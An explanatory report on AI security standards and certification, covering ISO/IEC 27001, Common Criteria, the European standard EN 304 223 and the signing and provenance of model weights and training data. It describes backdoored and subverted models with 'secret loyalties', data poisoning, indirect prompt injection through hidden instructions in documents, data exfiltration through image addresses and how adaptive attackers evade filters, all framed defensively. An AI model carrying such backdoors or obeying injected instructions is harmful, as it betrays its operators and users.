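# AI integrity by design: security standards, maturity models and certification for AI systems

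## Integrity, assurance and certification: the basic ideas

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of the data and computers they rely on, against people who would steal, alter or disable them. It takes most of its methods from cybersecurity, where governments, standards bodies and companies have spent decades working out how to build secure systems and how to give outsiders who cannot inspect a system's inner workings grounds to trust it. Their answers include written standards, catalogues of safeguards, audits and certificates, all of which now have versions for AI. Some of the terms AI security has borrowed are narrower than in everyday speech, so a certified company may sell a product that nobody has certified.

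### Three properties, and two meanings of integrity

Information security has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. US law defines all three, and the glossary entry *information security* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, reproduces the definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or share information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy it. Availability means that the people who need it can get it promptly and reliably.

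Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give examples of AI threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, breaches confidentiality. An attacker who plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, breaches integrity. An attacker who overloads a data centre until the service fails breaches availability. They think the three get very unequal attention. Outages immediately cost companies revenue, so companies protect availability without prompting. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a threat model and a defensive framework against the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, sets security levels and gives concrete guidance.

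They define integrity narrowly, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system's outputs or behaviour. This requires protecting the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure on which developers train and run the model.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses "integrity" more broadly. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, on his blog Schneier on Security, it covers the "accuracy, completeness, and quality of data", both over time and at any one moment. On this view, the undo button is a primitive integrity measure. *The Age of Integrity*, a later essay on the same blog, includes inadvertent mistakes as well as attacks, so a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has suffered an integrity breach even if no one manipulated anything.

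The two definitions classify real failures differently. Schneier counts biased results from hiring systems carelessly trained on large datasets as integrity failures. The narrow definition excludes them because nobody tampered with the systems. He also counts attacks that use small stickers on a road sign to fool a driving system, and prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The narrow definition excludes these too, because they leave the weights, training data and servers unchanged.

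This ambiguity is much older than current AI systems. NIST's glossary entry *integrity* lists more than twenty official definitions. Some require only that received data be unaltered, while one requires that data keep its "original quality and accuracy". ATIS's *integrity*, from a telecommunications glossary, gives a broad definition first and then notes that the word has a narrower meaning in formal security work.

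From here on, integrity has the narrow meaning unless otherwise stated. The narrow property is easier to check, since an examiner can compare a file with a trusted record of what it should contain. To check accuracy, the examiner needs to compare the data with the truth. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the agency's 2023 framework for managing AI risks, points out that for the data behind an AI system, the truth may not exist or may be out of reach. The word "unauthorised" is a weakness in the narrow definition. In data poisoning, an attacker leaves harmful examples for a developer to collect as training data, and the developer authorises every step of the collection. Banerjee and Aarne still count this as an integrity attack, and "unauthorised" has to be read broadly enough to include it for the definition to be useful.

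### The vocabulary of assessment

Secure by design means a maker builds security into a product from the first specification and takes responsibility for the outcome. Makers still commonly ship first instead and leave customers to add protection.

A control is a specific safeguard that someone can check is present and working, such as a firewall, a smart card, a guard or a written procedure. CCRA's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a product-testing standard maintained by a group of governments, distinguishes two properties of controls that an owner should be able to show, sufficiency and correctness. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed, and correct if they do work as claimed. A filter that removes every training document containing a listed phrase may be correct but insufficient, because an attacker can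 avoid the phrases. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system or organisation meets the requirements set for it.

A framework is looser than a set of requirements because it organises the outcomes an organisation should reach but leaves the means open. NIST describes its own frameworks as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", with a core of functions, categories and subcategories. A company can use such a document as a guide, but an assessor who has to pass or fail the company needs requirements definite enough to check.

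Conformity assessment shows whether something meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides the standard vocabulary. The object assessed may be a product, process, person, organisation or claim. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. Inspection examines the object and may rely on professional judgement. An audit collects information and evaluates objectively how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether the requirements are met and, if so, issues a statement of conformity. The issuer can repeat the checks later, which ISO calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement.

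Who assesses an AI system matters as much as how they assess it. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that drafts patient notes. If the developer tests the system itself, that is a first-party assessment. If the hospital sends its own engineers, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A laboratory that is independent of the developer and has no such interest makes a third-party assessment. ISO also classes an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant acts for the developer and under its control. It classes regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, since they represent users.

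ISO also distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, including freedom from conflicts of interest. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees can be independent and still struggle to be impartial.

A first party's statement is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification, which ISO describes as written assurance from an independent body. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. In Europe, national bodies recognised by their governments grant accreditation, and their association, European Accreditation, has 50 members. None of these statements is a contractual or legal guarantee.

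### Two models of assurance

Cybersecurity has produced two well-known kinds of certificate that differ in almost every respect, and most schemes for AI resemble one or the other.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation governs its security. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, describes its requirements as generic and intended for organisations of any type or size (IEC, 2022). An organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to treat them, and lists its choices in a statement of applicability. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Let's Go Back to the Basics*, the organisation may take controls from any list or design its own, and the evidence for the certification audit is its documentation "along with a few control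 tests". However, it may not skip any of the standard's core clauses on running the management system.

A *Certificate of Registration* (2026) for Cloud Gateway, a London networking firm, shows how little information a certificate contains. It names the company and the standard, describes the scope in one line as the provision of networking and security services to public and private customers, and refers to version 4.0 of the firm's statement of applicability. The latest issue dates from February 2026 and expires in March 2029, subject to annual assessments. This follows the usual cycle of yearly surveillance and full recertification every three years.

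Such a certificate shows a buyer that an independent auditor found a working system for managing security risks within the stated scope. The buyer also needs the statement of applicability to learn which controls the company uses. The certificate does not show how well any particular product resists attack, and BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* forbids clients to put the certifier's management-system mark on products. The scope deserves the closest reading, because an AI developer could hold a valid certificate that covers its offices and customer database but not the computers on which it trains models. That certificate would give little assurance to a buyer worried about tampered weights.

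Common Criteria certificates apply to products. The developer writes a security target, which states the threats, the claims about the product's security functions, and the assumptions about its operating environment. Evaluators then examine the "target of evaluation", which may be all or part of the product, with a stated boundary and in one or more permitted configurations. The CCRA, under which governments accept one another's certificates, warns against presenting an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

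Part 5 of CCRA's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out seven evaluation assurance levels. Each level requires more evidence than the one below it, and at higher levels the product must withstand stronger attackers.

| Level | Name | What the evaluators newly rely on | Attackers considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests, user guidance | Known weaknesses only |
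| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's design information and test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design, the implementation of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions, a more structured architecture | Moderate |
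| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal (mathematical) model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal correspondence between descriptions of the design, more comprehensive tests | High |

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means more evidence for the claims in the security target, not broader claims. A product with modest claims at EAL5 may therefore protect its owner less than one with ambitious claims at EAL3. According to CCRA, EAL4 is the highest level that is likely to be affordable to retrofit to an existing product line. A product certified above that level was probably designed with the evaluation in mind.

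An evaluated product gives its buyer a much more specific assurance than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does, but that assurance is conditional. CCRA advises buyers to check that the security problem in the target matches their own, that their environment meets its assumptions, and that they follow the developer's guidance when they install and run the product. If any of these conditions fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. A pass does not guarantee that the product is fit for a given use, and ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current edition of the same text, repeats that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties and methods it used. People will probably find new vulnerabilities once the product is in operation, and when the developer corrects them, the old result can lapse until someone re-evaluates the product.

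### Where AI departs from ordinary software

Both models were developed around systems whose behaviour programmers had written down. From EAL4 upwards, evaluators examine the implementation, which for software means source code. An AI system also has source code for training and running the model, but most of what the model does comes from patterns it learned in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a change to code, while poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace. An evaluator can use a cryptographic checksum to confirm that a file of weights is the one the developer released, which rules out a later swap but doesn't show what training put into the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend analysing the weights directly, among other defences, but call all of them "significantly underdeveloped".

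Testing is the obvious substitute for reading, but AI systems are hard to test. Many generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. NIST's concerns include reproducibility, the difficulty of deciding what to test, and an "inability to predict or detect" side effects except statistically. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 10,000 clean tests support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, and a service that answers a million prompts a day could still fail about 300 times daily. This estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, whereas someone who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

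Models also differ from ordinary software in how they can be repaired. When an evaluator finds a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines, change them, and retest whatever depends on them. This is rarely possible with a model, because an unwanted behaviour often has no single place in the weights from which an engineer could remove it, and further training against it may shift other behaviour that testers had already accepted. NIST warns in the same list that even unintentional changes during training may fundamentally alter a system's performance. Developers can instead put a filter around the model, which may protect users well enough but doesn't remove the fault.

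Frequent changes also make AI systems hard to certify. A supplier may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) or connect a new tool, and any of these can alter what the system does. Common Criteria results apply only to a particular version in a particular configuration. University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of old, undated teaching slides, puts an EAL4 evaluation at one to two years. Even if evaluations are now much faster, a certificate would not cover the current version of a product that changes every few weeks for most of that product's life. A model can also become outdated without being changed, because the conditions in which it is used drift away from the data it learned from.

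A Common Criteria evaluation separates the product being evaluated from its environment and makes assumptions about that environment. This separation is difficult to apply to a language model, because the model takes in text from outside and, as Schneier on Security puts it, cannot distinguish "between legitimate data and malicious commands". A web page that the model reads can therefore temporarily act like part of its program. The assumption that all incoming text is harmless would be false for any system that reads the web or email from strangers.

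ISO/IEC 27001 is better suited to change because its certificate applies to the organisation and stays valid when the product changes. However, the certificate provides very little information about any model. The standard's risk assessment can cover attacks on training data if the organisation thinks of them and knows how to address them. In 2023, NIST judged that existing frameworks did not comprehensively address attacks on machine learning or the risks of adapting third-party models.

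The older methods are still useful. A model runs inside fairly traditional software, on servers with passwords, logs and administrators, and an assessor can check those in the ordinary way. A thorough check of who can write to the weights file is worth having even when nobody can explain what the weights encode. Problems arise when a reader treats a certificate for the servers as an assessment of the model.

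### Four questions for any scheme

The same four questions apply to every standard, programme and audit that offers assurance about an AI system.

An assessor may examine an organisation, a development process, a finished product or the model itself, and a scheme's name often does not make clear which.

The question of who examines a system covers whether the assessor is a first, second or third party, who chooses it, who pays, and whether anyone has accredited it.

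An assessment's result can rest on different kinds of evidence. Policies and interviews can show that a company has a procedure for checking training data, and records can show that staff followed it. Learning anything about whether the procedure worked requires tests of the model or access to its weights and data.

A certificate may be valid for three years, or only for one version of a product. Readers cannot tell from its date whether the supplier has changed the model since the last assessment.

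## Secure-by-design rules for AI: the European standard ETSI EN 304 223

EN 304 223 is a European standard that applies secure-by-design principles to AI systems, setting minimum security requirements from the decision to build a system to the deletion of its data. Its publisher, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is one of three European standards organisations that the EU officially recognises. Most of the provisions concern what organisations do, such as keeping inventories and logs, and would suit almost any software. A few call for protection against attacks that nobody can reliably stop, and it is hard to say what would count as meeting them.

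### From government advice to European standard

The standard grew out of advice from security agencies. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidelines for secure AI system development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines cover four stages, from secure design to secure operation and maintenance.

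The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code based on these guidelines, for a global standards body to develop further. The consultation ran from May to August 2024. According to the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. These figures measure approval among those who chose to respond, not whether the measures stop attacks. The Code has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life.

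ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable" principles under the 13 headings when it announced the specification in April 2025. To become a European Standard, the text then needed formal approval, in a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes this as a consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. ETSI adopted EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on the last day of the procedure and published it the same month.

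The standard's provisions are almost word for word those of the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The main addition links the standard's roles to those in the EU's AI Act. The government promised on the Code's web page to update the Code to mirror the ETSI standard, but in May 2026 the page still listed no revision.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025. National adoption does not make the standard law, and the Estonian catalogue entry does not link it to any directive or regulation. ETSI presents the standard as a way to help meet the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but the Act sets its own legal duties.

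Two companion documents support the standard. TR 104 128 is an implementation guide with worked scenarios. TS 104 216, which matters more for assurance, is meant to explain how to evaluate an AI system against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development. Without an agreed test method, a company can declare that it follows EN 304 223, but two competent assessors could ask it for quite different evidence.

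### Requirements and recommendations

In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Because the standard is voluntary, its requirements bind only organisations that claim to conform or whose customers have written the standard into a contract. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

The standard assigns its provisions mainly to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy one in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. For end-users, the provisions mostly provide information and protection, although one also obliges them to protect sensitive data.

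| Stage | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff training, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 | Developers and system operators; also data custodians for training |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 | Developers and system operators; also data custodians for assets and supply chain; developers for documentation |
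| Deployment | Communication with users | 4 | 1 | System operators, with information from developers |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 | Developers and system operators |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 | Developers and system operators |

At the design stage, developers and operators must first record what problem they want to solve and what security risks an AI system would bring. This can lead them to build something simpler. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the British guide on which ETSI based its own, suggests that a firm that only needs sentiment analysis should consider a task-specific algorithm instead of a large language model. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as image input in a system that only handles text. Human oversight is generally a recommendation, but it becomes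 a requirement when an organisation counts it among its risk controls. The organisation must then build and verify the technical measures that make the oversight work.

Development has the most provisions. Developers must keep separate environments for building and tuning models, limit attacks through any interface they offer to outsiders, and publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of files) for the model components they hand over. They must document where public training data came from and how they used it, and should record the web address and time of each collection. Developers must test whatever they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test before deployment. The standard only recommends independent testers, so first-party testing is enough.

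At deployment, operators must tell users how the system will use and store their data, and where it is likely to fail. They should also help users during and after a security incident. Whoever retires a system must involve the data custodians and securely delete the data and configuration details.

Maintenance is the only stage with more recommendations than requirements, which is a weakness because AI systems change so often. Developers must supply security updates "where possible". They should treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but they can conform without doing so. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for anomalies is only recommended, so an operator could meet the monitoring requirement without anyone reading the logs. The standard also sets no expiry date for claims of conformity. ETSI (2026) addressed this problem separately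 in January 2026 by announcing TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuing conformity assessment, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing.

### A worked example: a document assistant on a purchased model

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from its contracts and internal policies. It buys access to a language model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. When an employee asks a question, the company's software finds relevant passages in the documents and sends them to the model along with the question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

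The supplier is a developer because it created the model. The insurer is clearly a system operator, but it is less clear whether it is also a developer. In the UK Code's table of common cases, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be just an operator, while one that creates an AI system for in-house use is likely to be a developer. The insurer fits both descriptions. The better reading is that it holds both roles, since ETSI's definition of a developer covers anyone who creates or adapts a "model and/or system", and the insurer wrote the system prompt, built the search and connected the parts. This matters because several duties, including the audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, fall on developers alone. The insurer is also the data custodian for its own documents. If it bought the model through a reseller that neither develops nor deploys AI, the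 reseller would probably fall outside the UK Code.

Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify conformity, so an assessor has to use the wording of the provisions and the guide's examples to work out what evidence to request.

**Threat modelling.** Developers and operators must analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks. The analysis should cover attacks such as data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's answers. For the insurer, a more pressing threat is an outside party's contract that contains hidden instructions to the model. An assessor could ask for a dated threat model that lists this threat, the control chosen against it and, as Sotiropoulos recommends, a test case for that control. If the insurer later adds a configuration option, it should have a record of reviewing the risks again.

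**Asset inventory.** All three roles must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. The insurer's inventory would include the model version, the system prompt, the document index, the access keys and the software that joins them. An assessor can check whether listed items exist on the live system and whether components running there are on the list. These checks provide strong evidence and require no understanding of the model.

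**Supply-chain checks.** The insurer must assess the risks of the external model, carry out due diligence on the supplier, and re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. For a chatbot built on a purchased model, Sotiropoulos suggests reviewing the documentation and known vulnerabilities, scanning the software packages automatically, and consulting published benchmarks or running new ones. The assessor could ask for all of these results and the model version they apply to. A company that downloads a model can compare the file with the developer's published hash, but the insurer never receives a file, so it has to take the supplier's word for which version answers its requests. Techniques for signing and attesting models would have to provide a way to verify this.

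The insurer must test the assistant before deployment, with the developer's support. Reasonable evidence would be the test plan, the prompts and documents used, the outputs, and a record of who accepted the remaining failures and why. The standard sets no pass mark, so if hidden instructions succeeded in 3 of 100 test documents, the assessor could confirm that the insurer had tested the assistant but would have no threshold for failing it.

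The operator must log system and user actions. An assessor could choose one answer from the previous month and ask the insurer to reconstruct who asked the question, which passages the search returned, which system prompt was in force and what the model replied. Sotiropoulos's advice on audit trails would make this possible. He recommends version control for prompts, records of query terms and document identifiers, and, for critical systems with compliance requirements, storage that nobody can overwrite.

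From this evidence, an assessor could judge fairly well how carefully the insurer built and runs its assistant. Only the test results are direct evidence of how the assistant behaves under attack, and they cover only the attacks the testers tried.

### What carries over and what does not

Many of the provisions are ordinary security practice applied to AI. Access controls, a vulnerability disclosure policy, incident plans and secure disposal work much the same way for a server that runs a model as for any other server, and they are easy to assess. They still matter, because an attacker may well use a stolen password rather than attack the model itself.

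The provision on public training data is more modest. It requires developers to record where the data came from, because ETSI accepts that they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". When someone reports a poisoned web page, a developer can then check whether its own dataset includes that page. The record does not keep poisoned data out, which is a task for data filtering, but a developer can fully comply with the requirement and an assessor can verify compliance.

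Provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to meet. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Read literally, this may exclude every system built on a language model. ETSI seems to recognise the difficulty, because it warns in a later provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are applied. Sotiropoulos reads the requirement more loosely and would meet it with threat modelling, standard controls, tests and monitoring, assuming that some attacks will get through. That is sensible engineering, but it commits developers and operators only to making an effort, whereas the provision requires them to ensure the result. Another provision lets operators weigh controls against cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so two conforming companies could have very different levels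 of protection.

The provisions of EN 304 223 do not justify full confidence in AI systems, although ETSI's publicity suggests that they do. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, Scott Cadzow, the chair of the responsible committee, said that the work behind it gives organisations "full confidence" in AI systems that are trustworthy and secure by design.

### Prompt injection

The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection, which arrives in outside content such as a contract, among the risks that make AI different from other software. The provisions never use the phrase and cover the risk only under general terms such as adversarial attacks and input sanitisation.

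Ordinary software has a similar weakness with a known remedy. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can insert their own command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no equally firm separation, because the insurer's system prompt, the employee's question and the retrieved contract all reach it as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to give priority to the system prompt, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in the contract but does not rule it out.

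Sotiropoulos recommends input validation against prompt injection. A filter can catch known phrases and hidden characters, but an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways, including as a plausible contract clause. Tests of defences in 2025 and 2026 generally found that models and filters could stop a large share of known attacks, but attackers who studied a particular defence and kept adapting could still often get past it. Blocking most of a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

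A persistent attacker can get past even a good filter. Suppose the filter stops 99 per cent of malicious documents and an attacker submits 200. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should succeed more often.

Supporters of secure design can fairly reply that a system can be reasonably safe without detecting every attack if a successful attack achieves little. Provision 5.1.2-6 applies this idea by requiring developers and operators to grant an AI system that interacts with other systems or data only the permissions its function requires, and to assess the risks of those permissions. The insurer could let the assistant read documents but not change them, and could run each search with the access rights of the employee who asked. It could also prevent the assistant from sending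 email or opening web addresses, including the addresses of images in its own answers, because an attacker can use such an address to send data out. A hidden instruction might then still cause a false answer, but it could not make the assistant send the company's contracts to a stranger.

This control is also much easier to assess than resistance to attack. An assessor can compare the permissions granted with the functions they serve, then attempt a forbidden action and see whether the surrounding software blocks it. The result does not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. The assessor would have to repeat the check whenever the insurer connects a new tool, but not necessarily each time the supplier changes the model.

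Limited permissions leave two problems unsolved. First, an employee may act on a false answer, for example by paying a claim that the policy excludes. Human review helps only if the reviewer opens the original document. Second, the standard ties permissions to whatever function the operator has chosen. If the insurer wants the assistant to read incoming email, search customer files and reply without approval, the assistant needs broad permissions, and the provision allows the insurer to grant them. The insurer decides whether to build an assistant with that much access, but it would have to document the risk. ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell their users.

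## Protecting training data and model weights from tampering

ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release and to record where public training data came from. A well-funded attacker could get around both measures. Banerjee and Aarne propose stronger protection for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, and want NIST to develop voluntary standards for it. Engineers already know how to protect a finished file of weights, but protecting the training data is much harder because nobody has a reliable way to find a few hundred harmful documents among billions.

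### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort integrity attacks by purpose. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, often while it works normally for everyone else. A sabotaged coding assistant writes poor code for all its users, whereas a subverted one might write good code for most of them but insert security holes into programs for government contractors.

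Developers are likely to notice sabotage because they already measure performance. Some subversion is also fairly easy to find. A political slant shows up in many answers, so evaluators can detect it by asking about sensitive topics, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worried most about secret loyalties, in which a model pursues an attacker's goals on its own initiative, without a trigger. They thought models might soon become capable of this.

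Attackers mainly tamper with models through training data. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, developers use huge amounts of text from the web. Anyone can publish text there, but an outsider cannot control whether a developer collects it or filters it out. In post-training, developers use smaller, mostly private datasets to teach the model how to behave. Tampering with these usually requires an insider, who may also be able to study the filters and write examples that pass them. Attackers can also replace the finished weights with a version they have poisoned elsewhere.

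Banerjee and Aarne think that states are the most likely attackers. They also single out company executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They are less concerned about ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or from stealing the weights.

### Protecting finished weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the string changes, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same string. Hashes are therefore a strong defence against swapped weights, but an attacker who can replace a model on a download site can often replace the hash published beside it. For this reason, developers sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

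A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the units the model processes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends one signature for the whole set. The signing software hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient checks that the signature is valid and belongs to someone they trust, then recomputes the hashes of the files on their own disk, which must all match those in the manifest. CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Recipients should verify the model just before loading it.

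A company that serves a model to customers also has to check the copy on its servers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking served models against a reference hash at regular intervals, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without that hardware, an attacker who controls a server could make its software report the expected hash while running a different model. It is much harder to fake the result when a separate chip measures what the server has loaded and signs the measurement.

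None of this yet helps a customer who reaches a model through an API, like the insurer in the earlier example. Banerjee and Aarne want standards to cover attestation of the model version and system prompt, so that users can check which ones they are using. Sharif notes in an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

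Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that several people approve each release and that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. A log should record who approved the release, what tests they relied on and how the model should behave. An assessor can check the approval requirement by attempting a release with only one approval. Requiring several approvals protects well against a single corrupt engineer, but less well against an executive who can pressure all the approvers.

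### Protecting and tracing training data

For datasets, Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets people read data but not change it. Several people should have to authorise a new version of a dataset. The developer should keep copies in different places and re-hash them periodically. A log should record each transformation, such as a filter that removes spam.

Provenance records should give the source address and collection time of web data and name the model that generated any synthetic data. A model can pick up another model's traits by training on its output, even when the output looks harmless and is unrelated to those traits. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when both models derive from the same base model, so developers should be especially careful with data generated by the model they are training.

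These measures, like the source records that ETSI requires, help mainly after someone discovers an attack. If a researcher reports poisoned files in a code repository, the transformation log shows which datasets the files ended up in. A developer that also recorded which data each training run used can then identify the affected models. Write-once storage preserves whatever is written to it, so it does not keep poisoned documents out.

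The filters need protection too, because an attacker could replace a good filter with a worse one. Developers can test for this by planting known malicious samples and checking that the filter catches them. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to keep the filters secret and to divide the work among separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. Such secrecy is hard to maintain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that technical insights, unlike weights, are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can leak some of them.

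### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the reference hash. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the developer computes the reference hash from a model that already contains the backdoor, and every later check succeeds. A signature also identifies the person or company vouching for the file, but they may not know about the backdoor.

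Hashes are also much less useful during training, because the weights change with every update and leave no fixed reference to compare them with. A developer could instead save the weights, data batch, random seeds and other details of each step so that an auditor could replay the run. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. One copy of a model with one trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200 petabytes.

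The developer could save far fewer checkpoints and let an auditor recompute the steps between them, but repeating a training run does not normally produce exactly the same weights. One reason is that processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. An auditor who gets slightly different weights may be unable to tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that others can reproduce exactly. Crude changes are easier to spot. For example, adding random noise to the weights sharply raises the model's error compared with the last checkpoint.

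Reproducibility is also a problem for finished models. Many people who run open models on their own computers use a quantized version, compressed to as few as four bits per weight. Someone other than the developer usually does the compression, so the developer's signature does not cover the file that people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly from the original.

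Part of the reason for this result is that the file format has no field for the software environment used to build the file. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying two settings that the published descriptions left out. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem with little effort. Exact recreation would expose tampering during compression, but not an original model that an attacker had designed to turn harmful when compressed.

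### Signed claims about training

Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching two sets of claims to a model's hash. Training claims cover the datasets, code, software environment and settings used to make the model. Release claims cover its file format, any code it contains, the results of security scans and the permissions it needs. Before a company moves a model into a trusted environment, an automatic gate checks the claims and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. For example, the gate would quarantine an unsigned download whose format can run code when loaded, until someone repackages the model or supplies the missing evidence.

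Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for testing it, but have not yet reported results. They accept that the gate may miss subtle backdoors. A signed claim can also be false. CoSAI's remedy is for recipients to stop trusting anyone who signs a false claim, but this works only if someone discovers that the claim is false. For claims about private training data, that would probably require an auditor with access to the developer's records.

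Software for signing models is ready to use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

Verification has not kept up. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checks are still manual when a server downloads a model. Many signatures also cover only part of a release. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), attackers could alter the unsigned templates and settings without changing the signed weights. Signing the whole release would have stopped the attack if someone had checked the signature when running the model.

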